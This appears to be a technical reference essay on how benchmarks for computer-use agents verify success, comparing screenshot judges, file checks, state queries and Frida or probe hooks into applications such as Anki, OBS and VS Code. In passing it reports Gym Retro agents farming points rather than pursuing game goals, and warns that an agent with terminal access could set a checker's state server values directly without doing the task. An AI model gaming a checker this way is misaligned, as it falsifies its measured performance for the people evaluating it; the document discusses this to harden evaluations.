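# Scoring computer-use agents by reading application internals: the case for and against

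## What a computer-use benchmark can look at when it scores an agent

A computer-use agent is an AI system that carries out tasks in ordinary software by clicking and typing as a person would, by calling programs, or both. Researchers compare these agents on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks with a way to decide whether each attempt succeeded. People can judge the attempts, but Rawles, Clinckemaillie and colleagues observed in *AndroidWorld* (2024) that this scales poorly. Most benchmarks therefore rely on an automatic checker, a program or model that judges each attempt, so an agent's published score depends on the checker as well as on the agent.

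### What happens in a run

*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a benchmark of 369 desktop tasks. For each task, a configuration file names a snapshot of a virtual machine and lists the commands that bring it to the starting state, such as downloading files, opening a program or resizing a window. Many tasks start in the middle of somebody's work, with documents already open. The agent then gets an instruction in plain language and a view of the computer, which may be a screenshot, the accessibility tree (the structured list of on-screen elements that an operating system or browser provides for screen readers), or both. The agent responds with actions, such as a click at pixel (300, 540), and sees the result.

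The loop stops when the agent declares the task finished or impossible, or when it runs out of steps (fifteen in the original experiments). The benchmark then does any cleanup needed to collect the evidence, such as saving an open file. One function fetches the evidence, and another compares it with what the task required and returns a score from 0 to 1. Thirty of the tasks are deliberately impossible, and an agent earns credit on those by declaring them impossible.

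Two benchmarks that are identical up to the fetching step could still give the same agent different scores, because their checkers look at different things.

### One task, scored six ways

Anki is an open-source flashcard program that groups cards into decks. One of the easier tasks in *MCPWorld*, a benchmark Yan, Wang and colleagues published in June 2025, is to create a deck with a given name. Suppose the name is "Chemistry".

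A checker can compare the agent's actions with a recording of a person doing the same task. If the person clicked the button for a new deck, typed the name and confirmed, the agent passes only if its steps match. It fails if it mistypes the name and then corrects it, or if it creates the deck by a program call. Xie and colleagues object that this method assumes a single solution for each task and penalises any other.

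A screenshot judge is a vision-language model that decides from images of the screen whether a task succeeded, regardless of the steps the agent took. *Design Space for Scaling Continuous Memory in Multimodal Computer-Use Agents* (2025) describes a typical set-up for two web benchmarks, in which the model receives the task description and the sequence of screenshots and returns a verdict. For the Anki task, it would look for "Chemistry" in the list of decks. This method needs almost no preparation for a new application, which is a large part of its appeal. But the judge can miss a new deck if a long list pushes it below the edge of the window, and it can mistake a name typed into a dialog for success when the agent never confirmed the dialog.

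A checker can search the accessibility tree for exact text instead of reading pixels, but the tree covers only what the interface exposes. Anki builds many of its screens from embedded web pages, according to *Hooks & Filters*, a chapter of its guide for add-on developers. The tree's contents therefore depend on how those pages label their elements, and a redesign can break the search.

An output-file check reads only the files that a task leaves behind. Anki keeps its collection in an SQLite database, an ordinary file on disk, and developer notes by mortii list a table in it named "decks". The checker copies the file after the agent stops and looks in that table for a row with the right name. A checker that copies the file too early could fail an agent that did everything right. In *Database documentation*, a thread on Anki's forum, a user reports that new cards no longer appeared in the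 database until he switched profile or closed Anki. Someone replied that SQLite does not try to support copying the file while it is open.

A state query requests the data from the application instead. Anki-Connect is an add-on that accepts requests from other programs on the same machine. A checker would send it the "deckNames" request, which returns the list of decks, as an example in FooSoft's *Anki-Connect* documentation shows. Alternatively, a script inside Anki can read the same table through the Collection object, which handles all operations on a collection file according to Anki's guide. The script would use the connection that Anki already has open, which should avoid the stale copy.

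The last option is a hook, which is code attached to a point inside the running application that reports when the program reaches that point and with what values. In the add-on guide's example, Anki calls every function on a list each time its review screen shows a question. An add-on author appends a function to that list, and the function then receives the card. A checker for the deck task would attach its code where Anki stores a new deck, in or near the DeckManager class listed in Anki's programming reference, and would receive the name "Chemistry" when the deck is created.

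Hooks can also miss events. In another forum thread, *Gen_hooks outdated*, an add-on author complains that the hook on Anki's window for adding cards does not fire when Anki-Connect adds the card. A checker that relied on that hook would pass an agent that added a card by clicking but fail one that added it through Anki-Connect. This is the same fault as in action matching, one level down in the software. The workaround in the thread uses a different hook, which also fires for cards added by other add-ons.

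The hook differs from most of the other methods in when it can check the agent's work. The file check and the state query are normally final-state checks, which run once, after the agent stops. Epoch AI's *OSWorld* page describes that benchmark's scoring as checks on end-state goals. A hook allows an event check, which fires during the run when a specified thing happens. In another MCPWorld task, the agent must create a deck and then delete it. The list of decks is then the same as at the start, so a final-state check on that list would pass an agent that did nothing. A series of screenshots might show the deck, if one was taken at the right moment.

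### What wrong verdicts do to a leaderboard

A false negative is a correct run that the checker scores as a failure. A false positive is an incorrect run that it scores as a success. Suppose an agent truly completes a share p of its tasks, and the checker fails a share n of correct runs and passes a share f of incorrect ones. Then

measured score = p(1 − n) + (1 − p)f

If n and f are the same for every agent, the measured gap between any two agents is the true gap multiplied by 1 − n − f. The agents still rank in the right order as long as n and f add up to less than 1 and there are enough runs to average out the noise, but their scores are wrong. False positives inflate the scores of weak agents most. With f at 5% and no false negatives, an agent that truly completes 5% of tasks scores 9.75%, almost double. False negatives lower the scores of strong agents most, and with n at 10%, even a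 perfect agent scores only 90%.

Checker errors are worse when they affect some agents more than others. Suppose one agent calls programs and actually completes 80% of tasks, while another clicks and completes 75%. If the checker wrongly fails a tenth of the first agent's correct runs because they took an unexpected route, and makes no other mistakes, the first agent scores 72% and ranks below the second, which scores 75%.

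Handwritten checkers can still score tasks wrongly. Xie and colleagues had people other than the annotator attempt every OSWorld task, partly to expose serious false positives and negatives. After four rounds of checks, they still expected more adversarial testing to reduce both.

### MCPWorld's proposal

MCPWorld is named after the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard by which applications offer functions that an AI model can call. An agent with MCP access to Anki can create a deck without looking at the screen. Yan and colleagues observed that most benchmarks, and often their checkers too, were designed for agents that click. They therefore used only open-source applications, which a benchmark's builders can inspect, modify and recompile, and attached the checks to function calls, events and changes of state inside each application. The verdict should then not depend on how the interface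 looks or what kind of agent did the work. The benchmark has 201 tasks in ten desktop programs, including Anki, the code editor VS Code and the 3D modelling program Blender. The method used to access a program's internals varies with how the program is built.

Proponents of reading application internals claim three gains. The first is robustness, and their main example is a debugging task in VS Code. The agent sets a breakpoint, a marked line at which a running program should pause. Nobody can predict when the program will reach that line, so a checker can't schedule its screenshot for that moment. The relevant evidence (the chain of active function calls and the values of variables) is also in memory and usually isn't written to a file. A hook on the debugger's pause event runs when the program pauses and can read all of this evidence.

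A benchmark can apply the same check to an agent that clicks, an agent limited to MCP calls and an agent that may do either, so all three can be compared fairly on one leaderboard.

The third is credit for intermediate steps. Most MCPWorld tasks have annotated key steps, milestones that the checker records on the way to the goal. The task of opening a file, setting breakpoints and starting the debugger has six. These distinguish an agent that completes four steps and then fails from one that never opens the file. But this credit depends on the agent following a particular route, and Yan and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with command-line access can reach the goal while bypassing some milestones.

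The case for all three rests on the design and the breakpoint example. Yan and colleagues ran clicking, calling and mixed agents through the benchmark, which shows that one checker can score all of them. They don't report how often their checks give false negatives or false positives, so measurements don't yet support the claim of accuracy.

They acknowledge several limitations. The approach excludes closed-source software, a limit they describe as deliberate. Writing a check requires understanding the application's source code, although they found that language models considerably reduce that work. They had tested only one agent framework, and the suite had no tasks that span several applications.

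### Strict and broad senses of "internals"

This method overlaps with its rivals more than the proposal suggests. Yan and colleagues sort earlier checkers into those that match actions, those that match the interface and those that match output files, and they put database checks in the last group. They criticise that group because data may reach the disk late or never, and because a check made afterwards misses anything temporary. Yet one of their own three techniques is to query an application's interfaces and parse its logs or databases, and one of their examples is a check for the correct final entry in a database. A query for "Chemistry" in Anki's table of decks would fit both their own method and the output-file group they criticise.

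Authors differ on what counts as reading internals. Yan and colleagues classify AndroidWorld, a benchmark of phone tasks, as matching external state, while the survey *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026) describes it as "directly querying system internals". OSWorld is also hard to classify. Its scripts mostly read files and interface elements, but for some tasks Xie and colleagues reached into running programs by opening remote debugging ports in the browser Chrome and the media player VLC, and by writing extensions for VS Code.

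In the strict sense, a checker reads application internals when it has a hook in the running process. The broad sense also includes state queries through an interface or a live database. Neither sense includes reading a file after the run.

Much of the case for robustness and fairness supports the broad sense of the proposal as well as the narrow one, because a state query, like a hook, works whether the agent clicked or called a function, and still works after the screen is redesigned. The breakpoint example and the argument for crediting steps that leave no trace support only the narrow sense. The main drawback also applies mostly to the narrow sense, since a checker can often query an application whose source code nobody outside the vendor has seen.

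### From console memory to phone databases

Checkers that read a program's memory are older than today's computer-use agents. In *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012), Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues wrapped an emulator of the Atari 2600 games console so that learning programs could play its games. A layer of code for each game identified the score and whether the game had ended, and the reward at each step was typically the change in score since the previous frame. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) explains that this layer finds the score by analysing the screen frame and the console's memory. The console had only 128 bytes of memory, which made it manageable to search for the score there.

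OpenAI's *Gym Retro* extended the idea to about a thousand games, each with a file that lists where in memory the game keeps its variables and a reward function built on them. OpenAI found many games in which the agent learned to farm points without pursuing the game's obvious goal. Better access does not solve this problem, because the checker had already read the score correctly and the score was a poor measure of the goal.

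Phones came next, with *AndroidEnv* (Toyama, Hamel and colleagues, 2021), which computed rewards from system events and from log messages inside the apps, across more than 100 tasks, many of them games. Toyama and colleagues contrasted this with OpenAI's earlier Universe platform, which mostly used a neural network to read numbers off the screen. Rawles and colleagues later pointed out that AndroidEnv's approach required modifying an app's source code and writing log statements for each task, which is effectively instrumentation in the strict sense.

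Two benchmarks from the spring of 2024, OSWorld and AndroidWorld, set the pattern. *Windows Agent Arena* (2024) identifies them as the first to test agents on a real computer and a real mobile operating system. OSWorld has 134 different evaluation functions, and AndroidWorld has 116 tasks in 20 apps. AndroidWorld's designers deliberately chose not to use AndroidEnv's method. They used Android's standard debugging tool to read files, app databases and system settings, and where that was impractical, such as when the task was to set a timer without starting it, they read the elements on screen. Because they left the apps unmodified, they could include software without available source code and reuse one check across many apps. A year later MCPWorld returned to the kind of instrumentation AndroidWorld had rejected, which limited it to fewer applications but gave a fuller record of what happens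 in each.

Both 2024 benchmarks have aged. According to the *OSWorld* site, XLANG released a repaired version in July 2025, which fixed tasks that users had reported, and a successor, OSWorld 2.0, in June 2026. The best agent in the original AndroidWorld paper completed 30.6% of its tasks. In *MobileWorld* (December 2025), Kong, Zhang and colleagues cite agents that complete more than 90% of them. *MAPLE* (2026) praises AndroidWorld for scoring agents from databases and logs rather than a model's opinion, but identifies 13 tasks whose design or success measure causes problems. Those 13 make up 11% of the benchmark, a larger share than the best agents still fail.

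## Deciding what evidence a task needs

The builder of a checker has to work out where the evidence of success will be before choosing how to read the application. For some tasks, the evidence is in a saved file. For others, it is only in the running program's memory, in an event that ends before the agent stops, or in how the finished work looks on screen. A hook is essential for a few tasks, unnecessary for most, and no help when success depends on appearance.

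### Comparing a correct run with its near misses

A good way to decide what evidence a task needs is to list the wrong runs that most resemble a correct one. If the task is to create an Anki deck called "Chemistry", an agent might do nothing, misspell the name, or type the name but never confirm the dialog. The evidence must distinguish the correct run from all of these. The task builder can perform each run by hand and then ask four questions in order.

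1. Do the files differ? If a script can find the difference on disk, the proof is in a saved file or database.
2. If the files match, does the open application differ when the agent stops? Then the proof is in memory only.
3. If the applications also match, did something different happen along the way? Then the proof is a passing event.
4. If a script could read every value the application exposes and still not settle the matter, does the picture settle it? Then the proof is in the rendered image.

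Files are the first evidence to consider because checking them requires neither source code nor a hook. But the files must be readable, and Yan and colleagues point out that some applications encrypt their data or use proprietary formats.

It is better to ask these questions about each condition in a task than about the task as a whole. One MCPWorld task concerns OBS Studio, a program for recording and streaming video. The agent must set a shortcut key for recording, which is a saved setting, and then test it, which is an event. Newer benchmarks split their tasks in this way. *OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes 1,000 generated tasks in 33 desktop applications, with an average of 6.9 checks per task. *OSWORLD 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) has 108 much longer tasks, which take a person a median of about 1.6 hours, with an average of 27.25 checkpoints per task.

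### States that nobody saved

In one of MCPWorld's VS Code tasks, the agent opens a file and folds all its code blocks, so that the editor shows only the first line of each. Folding doesn't change the file's text, so checking the file can't show whether the agent did it. In a task in the mapping program QGIS, the agent has to zoom the map to the extent of a named layer. QGIS holds the coordinates of the visible area, which a checker can compare with those of the layer. A screenshot judge could see that a layer roughly fills the window, but might not notice that the agent had zoomed to a different layer covering nearly the same ground.

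The code is still folded and the map is still zoomed when the agent stops, so a state query is enough to check either task without a hook, if the application supports one. The checker only has to run the query before the application closes.

Another option is to force a save before checking the result. The software that runs OpenComputer's tasks attempts this after the agent stops, in applications where saving matters. This is reasonable when the instruction doesn't mention saving. But two of MCPWorld's VS Code tasks explicitly tell the agent to save the file, and a forced save would wrongly pass an agent that forgot. For those tasks, the checker should read the file as the agent left it.

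A benchmark can also avoid the problem by including only tasks whose results persist. *OS-Omni* (Shen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) does this with 300 tasks across desktop, phone and web platforms, and scores each one from the saved state of the system. The team also wrote 18 applications, including a shop, a bank and a spreadsheet, which support 180 of the tasks and keep the data under the benchmark's control. This approach excludes tasks such as folding code, whose results are not saved.

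### The breakpoint example

Yan and colleagues base their main argument for hooks on the VS Code debugging task, because nobody can predict when the program will pause. The delay depends on the program's input and on which branches of the code it follows.

A screenshot taken one second after the agent presses the start button may show the program still running. If the checker waits a minute, the agent may already have resumed the program and moved on. The accessibility tree doesn't help, because it also describes the screen at a single moment. Even a well-timed capture covers only the open panels, and the panel with the relevant variable may be closed.

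A checker can use the files on disk to confirm that the source file exists and the launch settings are correct, but neither changes when the program pauses. The active function calls and variable values are only in memory.

A hook on the debugger's pause event can read this evidence at the right moment. The checker then compares the current line with the line given in the task and records the result.

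The example is less decisive than Yan and colleagues suggest. A program paused at a breakpoint stays paused until someone resumes it. If the agent stops there, a checker could query the debugger afterwards, and a late screenshot would probably show the highlighted line. The hook becomes necessary when the agent moves on, for example because it has to pass several breakpoints in turn, or because the program finishes and the debugging session ends. MCPWorld's other debugging task is closer to this case, since the agent must keep resuming the program until it reaches a specified state.

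### Tasks that end where they began

The case for event checks is clearer in the Anki task of creating a deck and then deleting it, because the final list of decks is the same whether the agent completes the task or does nothing. One hook reports the creation of a deck and its name, and another reports the deletion. The run passes if both events concern the same deck and occur in the right order. A simpler version hooks only the creation and then queries the final list to confirm that the deck is gone. This version would also pass an agent that used Anki's undo command instead of deleting the deck, so the builder has to decide whether that counts.

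Another Anki task asks the agent to add a deck, delete it and then undo the deletion. The final list would contain the deck even if the agent had only added it. FreeCAD, a program for designing 3D parts, has three similar tasks, in which the agent changes the editing mode, the system of units or the interface language and then changes it back.

Before writing a hook, builders should check what traces the application already leaves. Some applications log their operations or keep a list of deletions so that other devices can synchronise. Such a record might show that a deck was deleted but not the deck's name. That would rule out an agent that did nothing, but not one that created and deleted the wrong deck.

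A series of screenshots is less dependable. A clicking agent usually takes a screenshot after each action, so the new deck will probably appear in one of them, but an agent that calls functions can create and delete the deck without displaying it.

### How many tasks need a hook?

In a rough hand count made for this reference, 144 of MCPWorld's 201 published task templates (72%) had the proof of their final outcome in saved files and databases, 45 (22%) in memory only and 12 (6%) in passing events. None depended on the rendered picture alone. Most of the 45 memory-only tasks are in QGIS and Blender, where the instructions rarely include saving. The count is based on the templates' wording rather than the benchmark's code, and some tasks could fit more than one category. For instance, the simpler debugging task counts as a passing event but would count as memory-only if every agent left the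 program paused.

A state query can probably handle most of the 45. About 6% of the tasks would then still need a hook to establish the final outcome, although many others may need hooks to give credit for key steps.

MCPWorld's designers may have chosen tasks that suit their method. Yan and colleagues write that they drew on their own choices, suggestions from language models, and the applications' documentation, blogs and forums to cover each program's basic functions in realistic scenarios. The concern still has some force for the passing events, because people rarely create a deck in order to delete it, or switch FreeCAD to another language only to switch back, and more than half of the 12 are round trips like these. But programmers use debuggers every day, so the need for event checks is real even if these tasks exaggerate it.

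The objection is weak for the suite as a whole, because nearly three quarters of the tasks would suit a rival method just as well. It is more worrying that no task depends on the picture, because the benchmark then can't show where reading internals falls short, however carefully its builders write the checks.

The amount of visual work in a benchmark evidently depends a great deal on who proposes the tasks and how. Wei and colleagues had a model propose realistic tasks without looking at what the checkers could read. They later found 17 tasks with at least one condition that program checks could not fully settle, a number equal to less than 2% of the 1,000 tasks they kept. The true share may be higher, because their process also favoured topics with a reliable way to check the result. Most of the tasks in *OSWORLD 2.0*, by contrast, came from trained annotators who studied professional software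 and drew on online discussions, tutorials and their own experience. Of its 108 tasks, 45 require visual or spatial precision, such as exact placement or alignment.

### When the picture is the evidence

Wei and colleagues give an example from the diagram editor Draw.io of a condition that program checks can't reliably verify. The task requires an arrow between two particular boxes. A script can confirm that the boxes, their labels and an arrow exist. But if the agent drops the end of the arrow beside a box without attaching it, the file may contain only coordinates, and the script can only estimate whether a reader would see a connection. An arrow can also be attached correctly but hidden behind another shape. A hook would not help, because it would only provide the same coordinates slightly earlier.

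Wei and colleagues excluded all 17 tasks from the benchmark and their results, and kept them for diagnosis. Excluding them makes every score reproducible, but the benchmark measures agents only on work that a program can check.

*OSWORLD 2.0* keeps such tasks but limits the role of the model that judges them. Program checks come first, and the model decides only questions such as whether an edited image meets the visual requirements or whether an email suits its context. It answers a checklist of objective yes-or-no questions instead of giving a grade. The benchmark uses a judge prompt only if it was consistently accurate on labelled examples, including wrong results that were easy to confuse with right ones. Model judges account for 11.53% of the total score and for no more than half of any single task.

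These limits work better for partial scores than for the benchmark's main measure, the share of tasks that an agent completes in full. One wrong answer from the judge could make a complete task count as incomplete, even if the question carries few points. Tasks that need visual precision don't always need a visual judge. About 42% of the tasks require such precision, but models award less than 12% of the score, probably because much of the visual work leaves measurements or geometry that a script can read.

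*StatePortal* (Peng, Tao and colleagues, 2026) requires both a program check and a visual check to pass. The visual judge can overturn a pass from the program check but not a failure. The benchmark covers 61 tasks in ten applications, seven of them games. The paper cites OS-Harm, a 2025 safety benchmark for computer-use agents, as showing that program checks can miss failures visible only on screen.

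Peng and colleagues tested their visual judge on images of 40 application states, blanking each image in one version and covering it with stripes in another. The judge caught 77 of the 80 faults. The program check would have passed all 80, because none of them changed a value it could read. This shows that a visual check adds information, but it is only weak evidence of how well the check would catch an agent's near misses, because blank and striped screens are much cruder than a misplaced arrow and imitate software faults rather than an agent's mistakes.

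A second check also adds false negatives, because a correct run must now pass both the program check and the judge. In Peng and colleagues' calibration, the judge rejected 4.88% of the images it should have accepted, though the reference verdicts came from other models rather than people. Builders can reduce these errors by using a visual check only for conditions that need one and leaving exact values to the program, as Peng and colleagues do.

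### How well screenshot judges do

Screenshot judges fail most often when a small or hidden detail decides the outcome. In one of Wei and colleagues' examples, the agent must type "alpha" and "beta" into two adjacent spreadsheet cells but types both words into one, which looks right in a screenshot with faint grid lines. In another, the crucial evidence is an error message in a terminal and a missing output file. A screenshot may miss the error message because it shows only one scroll position. Shen and colleagues describe documents that look complete although the exported file or the internal formatting is wrong. A check on the file or the application's state can catch all of these failures.

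Wei and colleagues' judge was more capable than one that looks only at the final screenshot. It read the record of the agent's reasoning and actions, chose the steps most likely to contain evidence, and could request more screenshots. It still matched human verdicts on only 95 of 120 runs, while the program checks matched them on 113.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *WindowsWorld*, report better results. Their benchmark has 181 tasks in 17 Windows applications, and a vision-language model decides both the intermediate checkpoints and the final outcome. For 100 of the tasks, two people independently graded the agent's run, including a total of 518 checkpoints, and Li and colleagues compared their consensus with the model's verdicts. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the matches that chance would produce:

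kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. The judge's kappa was 0.87 on the checkpoints and 0.83 on the final outcomes. The outcome figure comes from only 100 verdicts, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.67 to 0.95.

The judge's errors closely fit the sorting scheme. It gave false positives when an action seemed to have worked but another window hid the actual state. A state query would read that state even with the window in the way. The judge gave false negatives when the agent briefly reached the required state and then minimised or switched the window. An event check would detect that the state had been reached.

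A kappa of 0.83 is high, but the scores can still be misleading. The best agent on WindowsWorld completed about a fifth of the tasks. If people and the judge each passed a fifth of the runs, that kappa would correspond to five or six disagreements per 100 runs. Errors in both directions would partly cancel out, but if they all went in one direction, an agent with 20 real successes could appear to have about 25 or about 15.

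The agents' success rate may also explain part of the gap between the two studies. When most agents fail early, many runs are obvious failures. Stronger agents produce more runs that are almost right, such as the two words in one cell, and those are the hardest to judge from pictures. A judge that performs well on today's weak agents therefore needs retesting when stronger agents arrive.

The table applies to one condition at a time, so a single task may need several rows.

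| Where the proof lies | How to recognise it | Check to use | Mistake to avoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved file or database | Files from a correct run differ from those of every near miss | Output-file check, or a state query if the file is late or unreadable | Forcing a save when saving was part of the task |
| Memory only | Files match, but the open application differs when the agent stops | State query | Closing the application before the check |
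| Passing event | A correct run and a wrong run end in the same state | Event check through a hook, often with a final-state check | Passing an agent that did nothing |
| Rendered picture | The values a script can read leave the answer open | Program check for whatever it can settle, then a screenshot judge with narrow yes-or-no questions | Asking the judge about exact values or hidden windows |

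## Getting access to an application's internal state

Builders can get the evidence a task needs by putting their own code inside the application. They can hook a compiled program while it runs, inject code into a program written in a language such as Python, or rebuild the application so that it reports its state. They can also leave the application unchanged and query it through an interface it already has or, for phone apps, read its databases.

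The main example is an easy MCPWorld task in which the agent must start a recording in OBS Studio. The agent might click a single button, as a person would, press a keyboard shortcut, or call an MCP function. The code examples below are illustrations, not code from any benchmark, and their function names are placeholders.

### From source code to hook

A hook into OBS Studio has to go in the right place among about 800,000 lines of source code. Yan and colleagues describe how MCPWorld's annotators found such places.

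With help from language models, the annotators first searched the source code for places where a check might go. In OBS, they might find the code behind the record button, the code behind the keyboard shortcut, a function that starts an output, and the code that writes video to disk.

They then used a debugger to study a correct run, noting which functions called which and how data passed between them. For the recording task, an annotator could pause the program at each candidate while starting a recording with the button, the shortcut, and an MCP call in turn. The button's code would probably run only when the button was used. The annotator would drop that candidate because a hook there would fail agents that used the shortcut or an MCP call.

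The next step was to pick the moment that marks completion. Yan and colleagues give the example of a function that changes the application's memory after an update arrives from a remote server. In OBS, the equivalent would be the moment recording starts, because a request to record can still fail, for instance if OBS can't write to the chosen folder.

Finally, the annotators wrote the condition based on the function's arguments, the calls that led to it and the value it returned in the correct run. OBS can also stream video and keep a replay buffer of the last few seconds or minutes. If recording, streaming and the replay buffer all start through the same function, the condition must require that the output is a recording and that the function reported success. Otherwise, an agent that started a stream by mistake would pass.

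The same hook could also work for two other tasks: one in which the agent sets and tests a recording shortcut, and one in which it changes the recording folder and format and then makes a test recording.

### Hooking a compiled program with Frida

Users normally receive a compiled program as machine instructions, without its source code. For such programs, Yan and colleagues used tools such as Frida, a free toolkit that inserts a script into a running program. Frida's developers advertise it with the words "No source code, no rebuild, no restart."

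A Frida checker has two parts. A controlling program, often in Python, runs outside the application, loads a script into it and listens for messages. The script, usually in JavaScript, runs inside the application and sets the hook.

```
# Outside the application
session = attach("obs")
script = session.load("recording_hook")
script.on_message(record_event)

# Inside the application
target = find_function("start_output")
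hook(target,
    on_enter(args):
        this.kind = read_output_kind(args[0])
    on_leave(result):
        if this.kind == "recording" and result == success:
            send("recording started"))
```

The script looks up the function's address in memory and attaches two pieces of code to it. One runs when a call begins and can read the arguments, and the other runs when the call ends and can read the return value. Frida's *JavaScript API* explains that each call has its own storage, called "this", so the script can save an argument when the call begins and use it when the call ends. The script then sends its message asynchronously, so OBS doesn't wait for the checker to process it.

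Frida's developers demonstrate the same steps on curl, a command-line program that transfers data over the internet. One command starts curl and hooks SSL_write, a library function that encrypts and sends data. At first the log shows only two memory addresses and a length. After a two-line change to the script, it shows the unencrypted text of the web request.

Frida supplies arguments as raw values without their meaning, so the builder has to know whether a value is a number, the address of some text or the address of a larger object. To learn whether an OBS output is a recording, the builder must know where the object stores that information or have the script call one of OBS's own functions.

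Finding the function can be harder still. SSL_write is easy to find because a library exports it, so its name stays available for other programs to call it. An application's internal functions may have no public name. Frida can look for them in the program's symbol table, a list of names and addresses, but it can list that table only on Apple's systems and Linux-based ones. It can also use debug information, which links addresses to function names and lines of source code. If a release build contains neither, the builder has to identify the function from its machine code or its behaviour. When several functions share a name, one of Frida's lookup functions returns the first match, so a careful builder would list all the matches before choosing.

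Debug information also matters when the condition depends on which calls led to the function. Frida has two methods of tracing those calls. The accurate method works well only with debug information or a debugger-friendly build. The other works on any program, but it relies on guesswork and sometimes lists calls that never happened. Both go back at most 16 calls unless the builder recompiles Frida.

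MCPWorld avoids many of these problems by compiling its applications from source. The benchmark's container, an isolated environment with its own software, links to the compiled program, which is stored outside it. A builder can therefore swap in a version with debug information without rebuilding the rest of the environment.

A hook installed late misses whatever happened before it. Frida can start an application with its hooks already in place. For plug-ins that load later, Frida can notify the script after a plug-in loads but before the application uses it.

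#### Permissions

On Linux, Frida normally gets its code into an application through ptrace, the system's debugging interface, as LIEF's *How to use frida on a non-rooted device* explains. Frida usually has to run as the same user as the application, or as the administrator. The system setting ptrace_scope can further restrict which programs Frida can attach to. At 0, a program can attach to other programs run by the same user. At 1, it can attach only to programs it started, according to the configuration file quoted in ma.ttias.be's *strace*. A benchmark that launches OBS through Frida may therefore work with ptrace_scope at 1, while one that attaches to a running copy may need it set to 0.

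On macOS, the builder may need to sign Frida properly. To hook the system's own programs, the builder may also need to turn off System Integrity Protection. Frida's troubleshooting guide warns that this weakens security. The risk is easier to accept in a disposable virtual machine than on a computer somebody uses.

When injection isn't suitable, the application can load Frida as a library. Frida's *Gadget* lists several ways to do this, including editing the source code, patching the program file, and using LD_PRELOAD, a Linux setting that makes a program load an extra library as it starts. This last method needs neither source code nor a patched file. The library can also run a script from disk without an outside controller, according to Frida's *Modes of Operation*, but the checker then needs another way to collect the results.

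### Injecting code into Python, JavaScript and Java programs

Programs written in Python, JavaScript or Java usually keep the names of their objects and functions while they run. Injected code can refer to them by name instead of by memory address, which makes the code shorter and easier to read. Yan and colleagues used small probes of this kind to read an application's objects, subscribe to its events or run a check inside it.

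A probe can listen for an event that the application already announces. If there isn't one, it can wrap an existing function in code that reports each call:

```
# Listen for an existing event
app.events.on("compilation finished", record_event)

# Wrap a function that has no event
original_add = decks.add

def add_and_report(name):
    result = original_add(name)
    send("deck added", name)
    return result

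decks.add = add_and_report
```

Listening for an event is simpler, and the documentation often lists the event's name. The builder must still check that the event fires no matter how the agent does the task. For example, Anki's hook for adding cards doesn't fire when the cards come from Anki-Connect.

A probe can wrap a function even if the developers didn't provide an event. But if part of the program stored a reference to the original function before the probe loaded, calls through that reference bypass the wrapper. The probe should therefore load as early as possible.

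This route requires a way to load the code into the application, such as an add-on, an extension or a start-up script. Anki loads add-ons and VS Code loads extensions, so a builder can often attach a probe without recompiling either application.

Frida can also work on such programs, but awkwardly, because it hooks machine code, and much of the machine code in an interpreted program belongs to the interpreter, which reads and executes the source. In Frida's Perl example, the script hooks a function inside the interpreter that handles calls to Perl subroutines. It then reads the interpreter's memory at fixed distances from known addresses to get information about each call. A checker for Anki built this way would have to sort through every Python function call to find the one that adds a deck, whereas code injected into Python can refer to that function by name.

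### Rebuilding an application so that it reports its state

*ScienceBoard* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applied this approach to scientific software. The benchmark has 169 tasks in fields such as biochemistry, algebra and astronomy. Its programs include ChimeraX, which displays and analyses molecules, and Celestia, which simulates the night sky.

They added a small server that starts alongside each program's interface and answers HTTP requests, the kind that web browsers send, about the program's internal state. Where a program had no suitable remote control, they modified its source code and recompiled it. For a task in Celestia, the arrangement might look like this:

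```
# Added to the application
on_request("state"):
    return {time: simulation.time, target: camera.target}

# In the checker
state = request("state")
passed = (state.target == "Mars"
          and abs(state.time - required_time) <= tolerance)
```

Access to exact values lets the checker ignore irrelevant differences. For example, when an agent has to display a protein in a required style, the protein's rotation doesn't matter. But results in astronomy often depend on the simulated time, so the checker has to read the program's clock. Sun and colleagues wrote reusable templates for exact matches, ranges, numerical tolerances and file comparisons, and filled in the expected values for each task.

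The server can also change some of the program's state, which helps to set up tasks. In one MCPWorld task, for example, the agent must stop a recording in OBS. MCPWorld restores an application's saved data before each run but not its live state, so the set-up has to start the recording.

Write access creates a risk, however. ScienceBoard's agents can use a terminal, and an agent that discovered a server like this could set the required values directly instead of doing the task. Before the agent begins, a builder should disable requests that change the state or keep the server out of the agent's reach.

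In OBS, the change could be as small as one line that writes a log entry after a recording starts successfully. AndroidEnv's log messages worked similarly. It takes more work to obtain the complete source code, install everything needed to compile it and produce a build that behaves like the original. Rebuilding makes most sense when an application has no usable interface and the benchmark needs many of its internal values. For a single event, Frida or a probe is usually easier.

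### Querying an application from outside

Many applications already have interfaces that return their state. OpenComputer relies on these and on saved files, and needs no instrumented builds.

Wei and colleagues used several kinds of interface. Browsers have debugging protocols, which developer tools use to inspect open pages. Many Linux desktop programs exchange messages through a system called D-Bus. LibreOffice has a programming interface called UNO, which gives scripts access to open documents. Other programs keep bookmarks, settings or libraries in SQLite databases. A checker could use them as follows:

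```
tabs = browser_debugger.list_tabs()
song = dbus.get("music player", "current track")
cell = libreoffice.sheet("Sales").cell("D2")
bookmarks = sqlite.query("profile.db", "SELECT title FROM bookmarks")
```

The spreadsheet line relates to an OpenComputer task in which the agent must write a formula that assigns a commission rate based on monthly sales. The checks require cell D2 to contain an IF formula and to give the expected rate. A checker that read only the displayed rate would pass an agent that typed the number by hand.

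#### OpenComputer's verifier modules

Each application in OpenComputer has a verifier module, a Python program that runs in the same isolated desktop as the application. The module provides commands, which Wei and colleagues call endpoints, and each returns structured data. Some return part of the application's state, such as a list of bookmarks, and others check a condition, such as whether a particular tag exists.

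An AI agent writes these modules. It first lists the parts of the application's state that a program could inspect, including preferences, plug-ins, history and project structure as well as the main document. It matches each part to a reliable source of data, writes the endpoints and documents them for the later stages that generate tasks. The agent also tests the endpoints on the running application and fixes those that fail.

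The modules average 17.7 endpoints each, or about 580 across the 33 applications. The benchmark's tasks contain roughly twelve checks per endpoint. This reuse is a major difference from MCPWorld, whose annotators looked for the decisive moment in each task. OpenComputer's agent tries to cover the application's state in advance and writes a new endpoint only when a task needs something the module doesn't provide.

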